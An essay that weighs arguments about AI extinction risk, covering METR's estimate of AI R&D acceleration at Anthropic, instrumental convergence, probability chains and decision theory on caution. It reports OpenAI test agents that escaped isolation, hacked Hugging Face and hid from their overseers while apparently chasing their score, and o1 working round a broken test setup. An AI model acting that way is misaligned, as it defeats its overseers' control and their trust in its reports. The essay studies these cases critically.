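METR's report of November 2026 is the most detailed outside evidence on how fast AI is speeding up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen people and examining internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, based largely on an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not explain the change.

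Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model said that it made them about twelve times as productive on average. If so, something else, such as waiting for experiments to run, must have limited overall progress, which only doubled. Staff may also have overestimated their gains. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already found that the company's staff survey showed little about the overall level of risk.

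The estimate of 1.9 also depends on how METR calculated it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary, reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. AI progress has also sped up before. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, found that the best scores on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI could do little research then, so a new training method can evidently produce a large acceleration by itself. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025.

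Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them might show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

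Critics also doubt that METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it needs the company's cooperation. Mother Jones reported that one co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. However, METR takes no money from AI companies and has publicly contradicted Anthropic. It said that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but says those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

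In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz infers that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. He also notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR was more cautious. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next twelve months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project. It also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

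Sceptics reply that a doubling does not amount to an explosion. Recent gains have depended on huge injections of money and computing power that may not continue, and OpenAI found only a small acceleration in its own models. Doomers can concede all this, because safeguards could fall behind even at the old pace. But neither company's figures show whether safeguards are falling behind, and AI might speed up safety research as much as everything else. METR had planned to help answer this by checking how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the project midway, according to Bot Mutiny. The evidence that superintelligence may come soon is therefore stronger than the evidence that safeguards will fail to keep up with it.

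### Goals that nobody chose

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly so that the model's outputs score better. Engineers do not write the model's goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow their AIs rather than craft them. A company decides what earns a high score, but many different goals could produce the same high-scoring behaviour, and nobody can yet read the numbers well enough to tell which goals a model has.

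Doomers compare training an AI with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out sweet, energy-rich food, because they left more descendants. It gave people a taste for sweetness rather than a wish for calories or descendants, and people now make sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. No one who watched those ancestors eat fruit could have predicted sucralose. Similarly, an AI system might behave well throughout training but pursue strange goals once it has new options.

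An obvious weakness of the comparison is that evolution has no foresight, while developers do. They choose the examples, look for bad behaviour and retrain the model when they find it. The model also learns from human writing, which is full of ideas about right and wrong. Shapira's list of objections includes the claims that such systems will be "aligned by default" and that a modest but aligned AI could help people align its successor. The useful and mostly well-behaved systems that people use every day are real evidence for this view. Doomers answer that a system that shares its testers' aims and one that has merely learned what they reward would behave equally well in tests, and would differ only in situations the tests don't cover.

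Both sides have argued about a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. A swarm of agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found ways to communicate, escaped from their environment, and hacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI noticed none of this until Hugging Face told it. METR investigated the incident and reported in August that about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation would score them.

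The incident supports the claim that training can produce systems that put a good score ahead of what their designers wanted. It also shows that isolation and monitoring can fail together at a leading company. It is much weaker evidence about extinction, because the agents were taking a test of hacking skill and took that assigned activity far beyond its limits rather than adopting a new goal. METR's explanation of their motive doesn't assume that they wanted to harm anyone or had any goal that would last beyond the test.

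### Why a system would want power

Almost any goal an AI system might have is easier to achieve with more money, computers and information, and hard to achieve once someone has switched the system off. For example, a system whose only aim is to prove as many theorems as possible has reason to acquire computers and to stop its makers from changing its aim, because it would prove fewer theorems with a different one. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, since systems with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones.

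Pinker has mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an alpha male's lust for domination. Animals that compete for mates and food evolved that drive, and nobody is breeding AI systems that way. But instrumental convergence doesn't depend on such a drive. A chess program takes its opponent's queen because that helps it win, without any craving for the queen. Shapira lists a related objection, that clever employees often work contentedly for less clever bosses. That is true, but most of them share their boss's basic values, could not take over the firm if they tried, and would face the police if they used force.

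A better objection is that the argument assumes open-ended goals. A system whose only goal is to finish one day's accounts has little reason to take over a power station. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that companies are training AI away from such limited goals, because customers pay for systems that keep working on long, difficult tasks. They cite a 2024 security test in which the program that OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to attack was not running because of a setup mistake. o1 found a way to start the program and obtain the answer. This is persistence within a single task, which legitimate work also requires. Nobody has yet observed an AI system pursuing a plan for years to protect its own goals, so this premise still depends more on reasoning than on observation.

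### Who would win

Yudkowsky and Soares think we can predict that a superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity but not how, just as an amateur can predict that a leading chess program will win but not which moves it will make. Their book tells a story about an AI called Sable that escapes and eventually destroys humanity, but they offer it as an illustration, not a forecast. In one ending of *AI 2027*, AI cures most diseases and wins people's trust, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker (2026) quotes that scene under the heading "Really? Really?" at the start of his second reply to Alexander in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

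A story this detailed is unlikely to come true as written, but doomers can fairly say that their argument doesn't depend on one. A sceptic can also fairly ask how a system would turn clever plans into physical power. Doomers expect a superintelligence to kill people without hating them, because it has other uses for their resources or because they might switch it off or build a rival.

The simplest countermeasures on Shapira's list are cutting the power or turning off the internet. These would work if people noticed the danger in time and knew which machines to disconnect. OpenAI did not notice the danger at Hugging Face, though someone else raised the alarm and the agents were far weaker than a superintelligence.

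Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker who briefly called himself an accelerationist, accepts much of what doomers say about the technology. He thinks recursive self-improvement is less than a year away and that AI may already outthink any one person, yet he puts p(doom) at or near zero. In Shapira's summary of their debate, this is because AI is "a multiplayer game". Someone has to pay for every data centre, and Narayanan argues that this market will stop any one AI from taking control of the future. He compares the doomers' scenario to a perpetual motion machine, because even a self-improving AI must wait for people to build data centres.

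This is a good argument against the possibility that a single system will suddenly get far ahead of all the others. If several companies have systems of similar strength, each has reason to detect and block a rival's attempt to seize power. The argument is weaker if recursive self-improvement turns a lead of a few months into a decisive one. Narayanan himself expects recursive self-improvement to start soon, though he thinks data centres will limit it.

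Competition among AIs also might not protect people. European powers competed for territory in Africa, but Africans were still conquered. Rival AIs might likewise divide the world's resources among themselves. The agents at Hugging Face cooperated even though OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, and the 500 or so that stayed out of the attack did not alert the company. But they all belonged to one developer, so their behavior is weak evidence of how competitors' systems would treat each other. Competition can keep people safe only if at least some of the strongest systems are on their side, so Narayanan's argument still depends on training working.

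Another hope on Shapira's list comes from the economist David Ricardo, who showed that a stronger party can gain by trading with a weaker one even if it does everything better. But he compared trade only with no trade, so his result doesn't show that the stronger party gains more by trading than by taking the weaker party's land. It also doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, but their work no longer paid for their feed, and owners kept far fewer of them.

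### One chance to get it right

Engineers made aircraft safe largely by studying crashes. Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligence is more like a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot repair after launch. Developers can test only systems too weak to overpower anyone. Such a system has reason to behave well whatever its goals are, since it would lose if it rebelled. Its good behavior is therefore weak evidence of how a later system that could win would behave. If that later system rebels, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake.

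Many people reject the argument at this step because they expect developers to fix problems as they appear, as with earlier technologies. The events of 2026 give this expectation some support. The agents at Hugging Face caused a serious failure, but nobody died, and investigators studied what had happened. Singal also reports that OpenAI decided that autumn not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, people may see many small disasters before a fatal one is possible.

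Warnings from weaker AI systems help only if companies act on them and the lessons still apply to much more capable systems. Closing a gap that one model used does not close a gap that only a more capable model could find. The pace of progress also matters, because developers will have many intermediate systems to learn from if superintelligence takes ten years to reach, but few if it takes one.

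### Multiplying the premises

One way to estimate the probability that all the argument's premises are true is to give each premise a probability, assuming all the earlier ones hold, and then multiply these probabilities. The figures below are illustrative and are not any real person's estimates.

| Premise, given all those above it | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| People build superintelligence by 2050 | 60% | 95% |
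| It arrives before adequate safeguards | 40% | 90% |
| Its goals differ seriously from those its makers intend | 30% | 90% |
| It seeks power and resists correction | 30% | 95% |
| It defeats people and any AIs on their side | 20% | 90% |
| People get no second try and die out | 50% | 95% |
| **All six** | **about 0.2%** | **about 63%** |

The pessimist's result is about 290 times the optimist's, although their figures differ by no more than a factor of 4.5 on any line. If the pessimist lowered every figure to 70%, the product would fall from 63% to about 12%, and nobody has data that could distinguish 70% from 90% on questions like these.

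That is one reason sceptics distrust such sums. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), Pinker complained that doomers build a chain of abstract reasoning by "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". More recently, he called their probabilities "moods with decimal points", a phrase Robbins quotes. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* goes further and argues that the real problem with the doomers is their framing, not their numbers. On this view, anyone who fills in the table has already accepted the industry's account of how powerful its products will be.

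Doomers, by contrast, think these calculations make catastrophe look too unlikely. Yudkowsky calls the usual mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about 50% at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won. Surviving the early stages is evidence that a candidate is strong, so the probabilities for the later stages should have been higher.

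The same error can be large in the case of AI. Imagine someone who is evenly divided between two pictures of the world. In one, AI is hard to control and each premise has a 90% chance of holding. In the other it is easy to control and each has a 30% chance. Taken singly, every premise gets the average, 60%, and multiplying six of those gives about 5%. But the correct calculation works out each picture separately and then averages the results:

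0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 27%

Multiplying the averages overlooks how the premises are connected. If the first few are true, AI is probably hard to control, which makes the later ones more likely. The product also leaves out every other route to catastrophe, including human misuse of AI and people gradually giving up control without AI having to take it by force.

Careful conditioning corrects Silver's mistake, but Pinker's objection still applies because the inputs are guesses. The individual rows are more useful than the total, since they show where two people disagree. The optimist and the pessimist here disagree most about whether AI could defeat people and the AIs on their side, so new evidence on that question would do the most to narrow their disagreement.

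## Why high stakes may justify caution even when disaster is unlikely

The optimist in the table above ended up with about a 0.2% chance that AI kills everyone, which means 16 million expected deaths. Four arguments support caution even when the probability is this small, and people often treat them as one. The first multiplies the probability of disaster by its size. The second gives bad outcomes more weight than their probability alone would give them. The third, the argument from irreversibility, is that people can end a delay but cannot undo extinction. The fourth, the argument from precaution, compares the worst that could happen under each option, without using probabilities. These arguments have different premises, so someone can reject one and accept another.

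### Expected value and "Astronomical Waste"

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Anyone who argues for caution on this basis must accept that people should choose the option with the highest expected value, that extinction would be a far greater loss than successful AI would be a gain, and that holding back would reduce the risk of extinction. A small chance of extinction can then outweigh a large chance of successful AI.

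The size of the loss from extinction depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He argued that the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, supposes that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and normally supports 10 billion people. If the survivors of the smaller war take a thousand years to recover, that war destroys nearly 8,000 billion years of human life. The war that kills everyone destroys more than a million times as much, because nobody lives afterwards.

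In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) applied similar reasoning to space, beginning with an apparent case for speed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once. Every century of delay in settling it therefore loses about 10²³ potential lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could also run simulated minds with experiences like ours, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second. Bostrom insists only that the figures are huge, not that they are exact. On these numbers, settling the supercluster one second sooner would do more good than almost any charity.

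Galaxies last for billions of years, while people could realistically speed up or delay space settlement by only years or decades. Suppose the galaxies' resources lasted a billion years and provided the same benefit each year. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total, and so, on average, would a one-percentage-point increase in the risk of losing everything. That is why Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". By the same arithmetic, a one-in-100-million reduction in risk would make up for a ten-year delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers who use the phrase usually mean the loss from never settling space, not the loss from settling it late.

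Bostrom's conclusion favours safety, so it supports delaying AI only if the delay lowers the total risk from all causes. An accelerationist who expects AI to protect humanity from engineered pandemics could use the same calculation to argue for developing AI faster.

### Whether distant people count equally

Bostrom assumes that a happy life is worth as much in a million years as it is today. He notes that someone could discount the future somewhat and still consider the waste enormous. But discounting greatly changes how much delay is worth accepting to reduce risk. At a discount rate of 1% a year, putting off the whole future by one year lowers its present worth by about 1%. Reducing risk by one percentage point is then worth roughly one year's delay, however many stars people might settle. Utilitarians, who want to maximise total well-being, usually reject such discounting, arguing that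 a person's pain matters just as much if it happens later.

Others hold a person-affecting view, which counts only people who exist or will exist anyway, and so excludes the trillions who might never be born. Bostrom accepts that, on this view, extinction is bad mainly because it cuts short the lives of people already alive, by an average of perhaps 40 years each. That would be a terrible disaster, but roughly as large as world poverty or disease. People who hold this view must also weigh the chance of dying in a catastrophe against the chance of dying of old age before better technology arrives, a problem Bostrom took up again in a 2026 paper.

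Even people who count everyone equally may not reach Bostrom's result. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who claim the risk is very high help their opponents, according to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023). A simple calculation shows how this could happen. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century and survives this one, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would then save 1% of five centuries, or five years, instead of 10 million.

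Doomers can reply that the danger from AI is temporary. If people survive the arrival of a superintelligence that shares their aims, it might keep later risks very low. That would restore most of the value of the future, but it requires people who are pessimistic about the short run to be optimistic about the long run. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a post on the same forum, raises a related doubt. Preventing an extinction may mostly lead to futures slightly better than extinction, and do little to bring about the very good ones that account for most of the expected value.

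### Tiny probabilities of huge stakes

If a large enough stake can outweigh any small probability, remote possibilities could dominate every decision. Pettigrew compares two donations. One pays for malaria nets and has a 90% chance of saving ten young children, who would each live another 70 years, for an expected gain of 630 years of life. The other lowers the chance of human extinction by only one in a million billion, but its expected gain is about 9,000 years of life because the future might contain so many people. Many people feel that something has gone wrong when the second donation ranks above an almost certain rescue of ten children.

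Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of how to value gambles has one of three unattractive features. Imagine a woman who will die tonight unless she uses a ticket that guarantees her one more happy year. She can swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving her ten years, then for one with a slightly lower chance of giving her a hundred, and so on. Each swap multiplies the number of years by ten and takes away only a thousandth of her remaining chance. After 10,000 swaps, she will almost certainly die tonight, with about one chance in 22,000 of living an unimaginably long time.

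Under a "reckless" theory, every swap is worth making, while under a "timid" one she should stop at some point, even though the next ticket offers vastly more for a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if ticket A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. Francis, in a *Summary* of the paper, illustrates timidity with a person who runs out of toilet paper because walking to the shops carries a small risk of death. In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that if formal decision theory leads to paradox when the values are huge, people can reasonably do without it there, as they have for most of history.

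This problem is much worse for Pettigrew's donor than for a government deciding what to do about AI. Most published estimates of the chance of catastrophe are about 5% or higher, and few people would board a plane with a 5% chance of crashing. A person can treat one in a million billion as zero and still take 5% seriously. But the calculation should use the amount by which a policy changes the risk, which could be much smaller than the risk itself. A treaty that every country obeyed might reduce the risk by several percentage points, while one that drove research into secret laboratories might not reduce it at all, or might even increase it.

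### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Another argument starts from the premise that people may reasonably prefer a safer option even when a gamble has the same or a slightly higher expected value, and it doesn't require an enormous future. It also assumes that going ahead with AI is the gamble and that whoever makes the decision should share this preference for safety. Pettigrew's example is Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none, an average of 50. She would have to choose the second reserve to maximise expected value, but she could sensibly choose the first.

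The hundredth bird pleases her as much as the first, so her caution does not come from getting tired of birds. Economists usually describe a different kind of risk aversion, in which each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. Jones's model of growth and AI risk relies on that kind.

The philosopher Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, gives a formula for Sheila's kind of caution. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, it comes to

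value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

If r(p) is p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) is p², a 0.5 chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only 0.25. The gamble is then worth 25 birds to Sheila, less than 49.

Loss aversion differs from risk aversion. A loss-averse person minds losing $100 more than they enjoy winning $100, so describing the same outcomes from a different starting point can change their choice. Sheila's choice depends only on how many birds she might see. Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities, can't explain her choice either, because she knows the odds are even. An ambiguity-averse person would rather bet on an urn with 125 blue balls and 125 green ones than on an urn with 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments*, Buchak treats ambiguity aversion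 and risk aversion as separate reasons to attend to the worst case. Both could apply to AI, but better estimates of the danger would reduce only the caution that comes from ambiguity aversion.

Buchak's climate example shows how much attitudes to risk can matter. An industrious policy gives future people a 5% chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000, and a 95% chance of prosperity, worth 500. A precautionary policy cuts the chance of drastic warming to 1% but leaves people with 0 if it doesn't happen. The industrious policy has the higher expected value, −25 against −100. If r(p) is p to the power of 2.5, the values become about −764 and −248, and the precautionary policy is better. Over a hundred small bets, good and bad luck would nearly cancel out. Attitudes to risk matter most when a choice can't be repeated and one outcome is far worse than the others, as in both the climate example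 and an extinction risk from AI.

Buchak accepts that some reasonable people would choose the industrious policy for themselves. But she argues that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, we should assume they are as cautious as a reasonable person can be. If the seat belts in the back are broken, a driver needs his passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but he doesn't need their permission to fix the belts first and arrive late. Future people cannot give permission, so Buchak thinks policymakers should act cautiously on their behalf.

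Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reject this. They ask why complaints about taking too many risks should count for more than complaints about taking too few, and Buchak admits that she can't explain this. They point out that it seems fine to give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash without knowing how the friend feels about risk. They suspect that examples like the seat belts show only that people shouldn't expose others to serious harm without consent. Large decisions also affect who will be born and how cautious those people will be, so there may be no fixed set of future attitudes to risk to consult.

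Risk aversion about the whole future can also make extinction preferable to survival. Suppose that survival has a 70% chance of leading to a long happy future, worth 100, and a 30% chance of a long miserable one, worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected value of survival is 40. With r(p) = p², its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.49 × 200, or −2, so a person this risk-averse should prefer extinction. Pettigrew argues that a cautious utilitarian might therefore have to work towards a painless end to humanity. In a later version of the paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he stays neutral on whether this discredits utilitarian ways of valuing the future.

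Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that someone who fears a miserable future should work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism. Whatever a person's attitude to risk, it is better to make a possible miserable future happy than to replace it with extinction. Trying to cause extinction would also probably be painful and might leave survivors in a worse world. This is a convincing reason not to hasten extinction, but it doesn't remove the difficulty for doomers, because risk aversion supports caution about AI only if AI makes the worst outcomes more likely. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction would have to ask whether tyranny is more likely to result from AI or from the policing needed to enforce a lasting ban on it.

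### Keeping options open

Because extinction is permanent and a company that postpones an AI release can still go ahead next year, waiting has what economists call option value, the benefit of being able to decide later with better information. This argument assumes that the harm would be permanent, that people can resume after a delay without unacceptable losses, and that they will learn something useful while they wait.

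For example, suppose that AI has a 95% chance of being safe, worth 100, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster, worth −1,000. Going ahead now has an expected value of 45. If ten years of research would lower the benefit to 90 but reveal whether AI was safe, people could proceed only if it was, and the expected value would be 85.5 (0.95 × 90). Waiting is nearly twice as good, even though going ahead now is better than never going ahead. But if the research revealed nothing, people would face the same risk for a smaller benefit, and the expected value of going ahead would fall to 35.5.

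In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), the economists Acemoglu and Lensman model the adoption of technologies such as generative AI. A planner oversees an economy in which every sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and may be unable to switch back. The planner grows more confident that the technology is safe with every year that passes without a disaster. The planner is risk-neutral, so none of the caution in the results comes from risk aversion.

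In their model, a sector should switch when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. It multiplies the probability that a disaster will ever come (μ), the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming (λ), and the chance that the sector cannot switch back (η). The bracket contains the lasting loss from being stuck, which is the old output the sector gives up plus the damage (δ) beyond what the new technology produces. The g terms are growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future.

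Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% probability of disaster and an average wait of 20 years if one is coming. Half the sectors that have switched could not go back to the old technology, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the planner's estimate of the probability falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the economy should take about 40 years to switch completely, and under the formula no sector should switch for roughly the first 18.

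If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, the full switch should take almost 60 years. In this model, faster growth can be a reason to switch more slowly, contrary to what accelerationists would usually expect. A technology that grows faster also does more damage if it goes wrong, and most of its benefits lie so far in the future that little is lost by waiting a few years. This result holds only for sectors where the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. Where the damage would be small, faster growth is a reason to switch sooner. In either case, private firms switch too early if they bear only part of the damage.

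These figures are not a timetable for AI. The model covers disasters caused by using a technology, but an AI system might also cause one during development. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted them. The model's disasters are harmful but survivable, whereas extinction would leave no one to switch back to the older technology. Perhaps most importantly, the model's planner learns just as quickly whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people how to use it safely, which would justify trying it in a few sectors, or might increase the danger.

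Delay can also do permanent harm. People who die while waiting for a cure cannot benefit when it arrives, and a temporary pause could turn into lasting stagnation. Until 2023, official American guidance on regulation let agencies defer a decision while they gathered data, but warned that deferral has drawbacks too. The irreversibility of extinction is therefore a good reason to give up some benefits to gain time, particularly if people use that time for safety research, but it doesn't determine how much they should give up.

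### Guarding against the worst case

The three arguments so far rely on probabilities, but the estimates for AI may be too unreliable to use. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and sees no basis for an answer. When people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them, economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

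One response is to follow the maximin rule and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with two options. One might bring you $100 or get you shot, and the other might bring you $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser. Gardiner uses maximin to make sense of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof that it will happen.

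Gardiner recommends maximin only under three conditions, which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls. People must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Hopster observes that everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree on this requirement, which rules out demands for precautions against far-fetched threats.

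Sunstein relaxes the condition about gains. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one option's worst outcome is much worse than the other's, the possible gains are not hugely different, and caution doesn't cause extremely large losses. Judging this requires a rough idea of how good or bad the outcomes are, but no probabilities. Without such limits, maximin can be absurd. If a new technology might either bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million, someone who always followed maximin would ban it.

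A common objection is that maximin demands infinite risk aversion. Sunstein answers that the rule is meant for cases where people have no probabilities to ignore. He accepts that such cases are rare, and regulators can often at least give a range. A range may be enough to decide, since someone who would go ahead only if the risk were below 1%, and is sure it is between 2% and 50%, can decide not to without choosing a specific number. Buchak, who thinks people can use probabilities, rejects maximin even for very cautious people because it gives no weight to the chance that things go well.

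The objection that precaution counts against inaction as well as action is harder to answer. Building superintelligence might end in extinction, but if humanity refused to build it, it might die out in a pandemic that AI could have stopped. If extinction is the worst outcome either way, maximin gives no reason to prefer one choice over the other. A doomer will say that extinction from AI is the more realistic threat, and may well be right, but that reply compares probabilities, which maximin doesn't use. A society that faced hundreds of possible catastrophes could also spend everything it had on preventing the first few.

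Past examples are another reason to apply the rule with care. Gardiner offered genetically modified crops as a good case for it, and the social theorist Jon Elster had earlier offered nuclear power. Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date. He warns that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Yet he also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when people face a real but unknown chance of catastrophe and it would be imprudent to wait and learn. He is willing to accept the risk that people will take too many precautions.

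AI fits two of Gardiner's conditions fairly well, since the probabilities are unreliable and extinction is an outcome that hardly anyone could accept. The condition about gains is harder to meet, because a patient whose only hope is a treatment that AI might discover cares a great deal about the gains that caution would forgo. A ban on superintelligence that allowed narrow medical AI would come closer to meeting that condition than a ban on all advanced AI, but only if narrow systems could find the treatment.

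## Whether AI can solve problems beyond human reach

How much that patient would lose by waiting depends on what AI could find that people could not. A problem may be beyond human reach because people would take too long to solve it, because it is too complex for them, or because the solution costs too much.

Progress against cancer has been slow. Amodei notes in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, a 95% reduction would take almost 150 years. Alzheimer's disease may be too complex for people to work out. Researchers still don't know what causes it, though they know that a protein called beta-amyloid is involved somehow. Doctors can already tailor a cancer treatment to the genome of a patient's tumour, but cost is the main obstacle because the work takes a great deal of money and expert time.

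Doing without AI would delay solutions to problems that people could solve, but more slowly. Only problems too complex for people would stay unsolved forever, and nobody can know in advance which problems those are.

### A century of biology in ten years

Amodei describes "powerful AI" as millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. Each copy could work by itself for days or weeks at 10 to 100 times human speed, and could direct laboratory experiments through a computer. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He guesses that within five to ten years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make as much progress as human scientists alone would make in 50 to 100 years.

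That progress would include preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more, preventing Alzheimer's, and curing most mental illness. He also thinks people might live to about 150. These are his guesses about a world where everything goes right with AI, and he expects many of the details to be wrong.

He starts by observing that a few discoveries drive most progress in biology. One is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that scientists adapted from the immune system of bacteria. He estimates that such discoveries happen about once a year and account for more than half of all progress, and that enough additional talent could make them ten times as frequent. The same few researchers tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s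 but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Researchers who have made one big discovery also attract more money and better students, which could explain some of their later success. Missed opportunities are also easy to recognise in hindsight, after people have forgotten the equally promising ideas that failed.

Amodei rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world in days, and he names five limits on what it could do. Experiments on cells and animals take time. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, which has many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic, so even enormous computing power would extend predictions only slightly. Laws, habits and governments slow change, and nobody can engineer around the laws of physics. Many experiments also depend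 on the results of earlier ones, so he is very sceptical that biology could make a hundred years of progress in one year.

Amodei measures the benefits of AI against what people would achieve anyway, and he thinks human scientists are on track to eliminate most cancer this century without it. His forecast therefore supports the claim that holding back AI would delay such advances by decades, which for most people who are ill today would mean the rest of their lives. But it gives no reason to think people could never make them unaided.

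### What AI has already done

The clearest success in biology is AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Measuring a single shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold came close to the measurements for most of them. Two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei treats it as proof that AI can succeed where decades of careful human modelling did not, though he concedes it is a narrow tool. Doomers can point out that narrow AI of this kind carries little of the danger they fear.

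AI systems have improved very quickly in mathematics. In October 2025, a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had only found published solutions that the keeper of a website about the problems had missed. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

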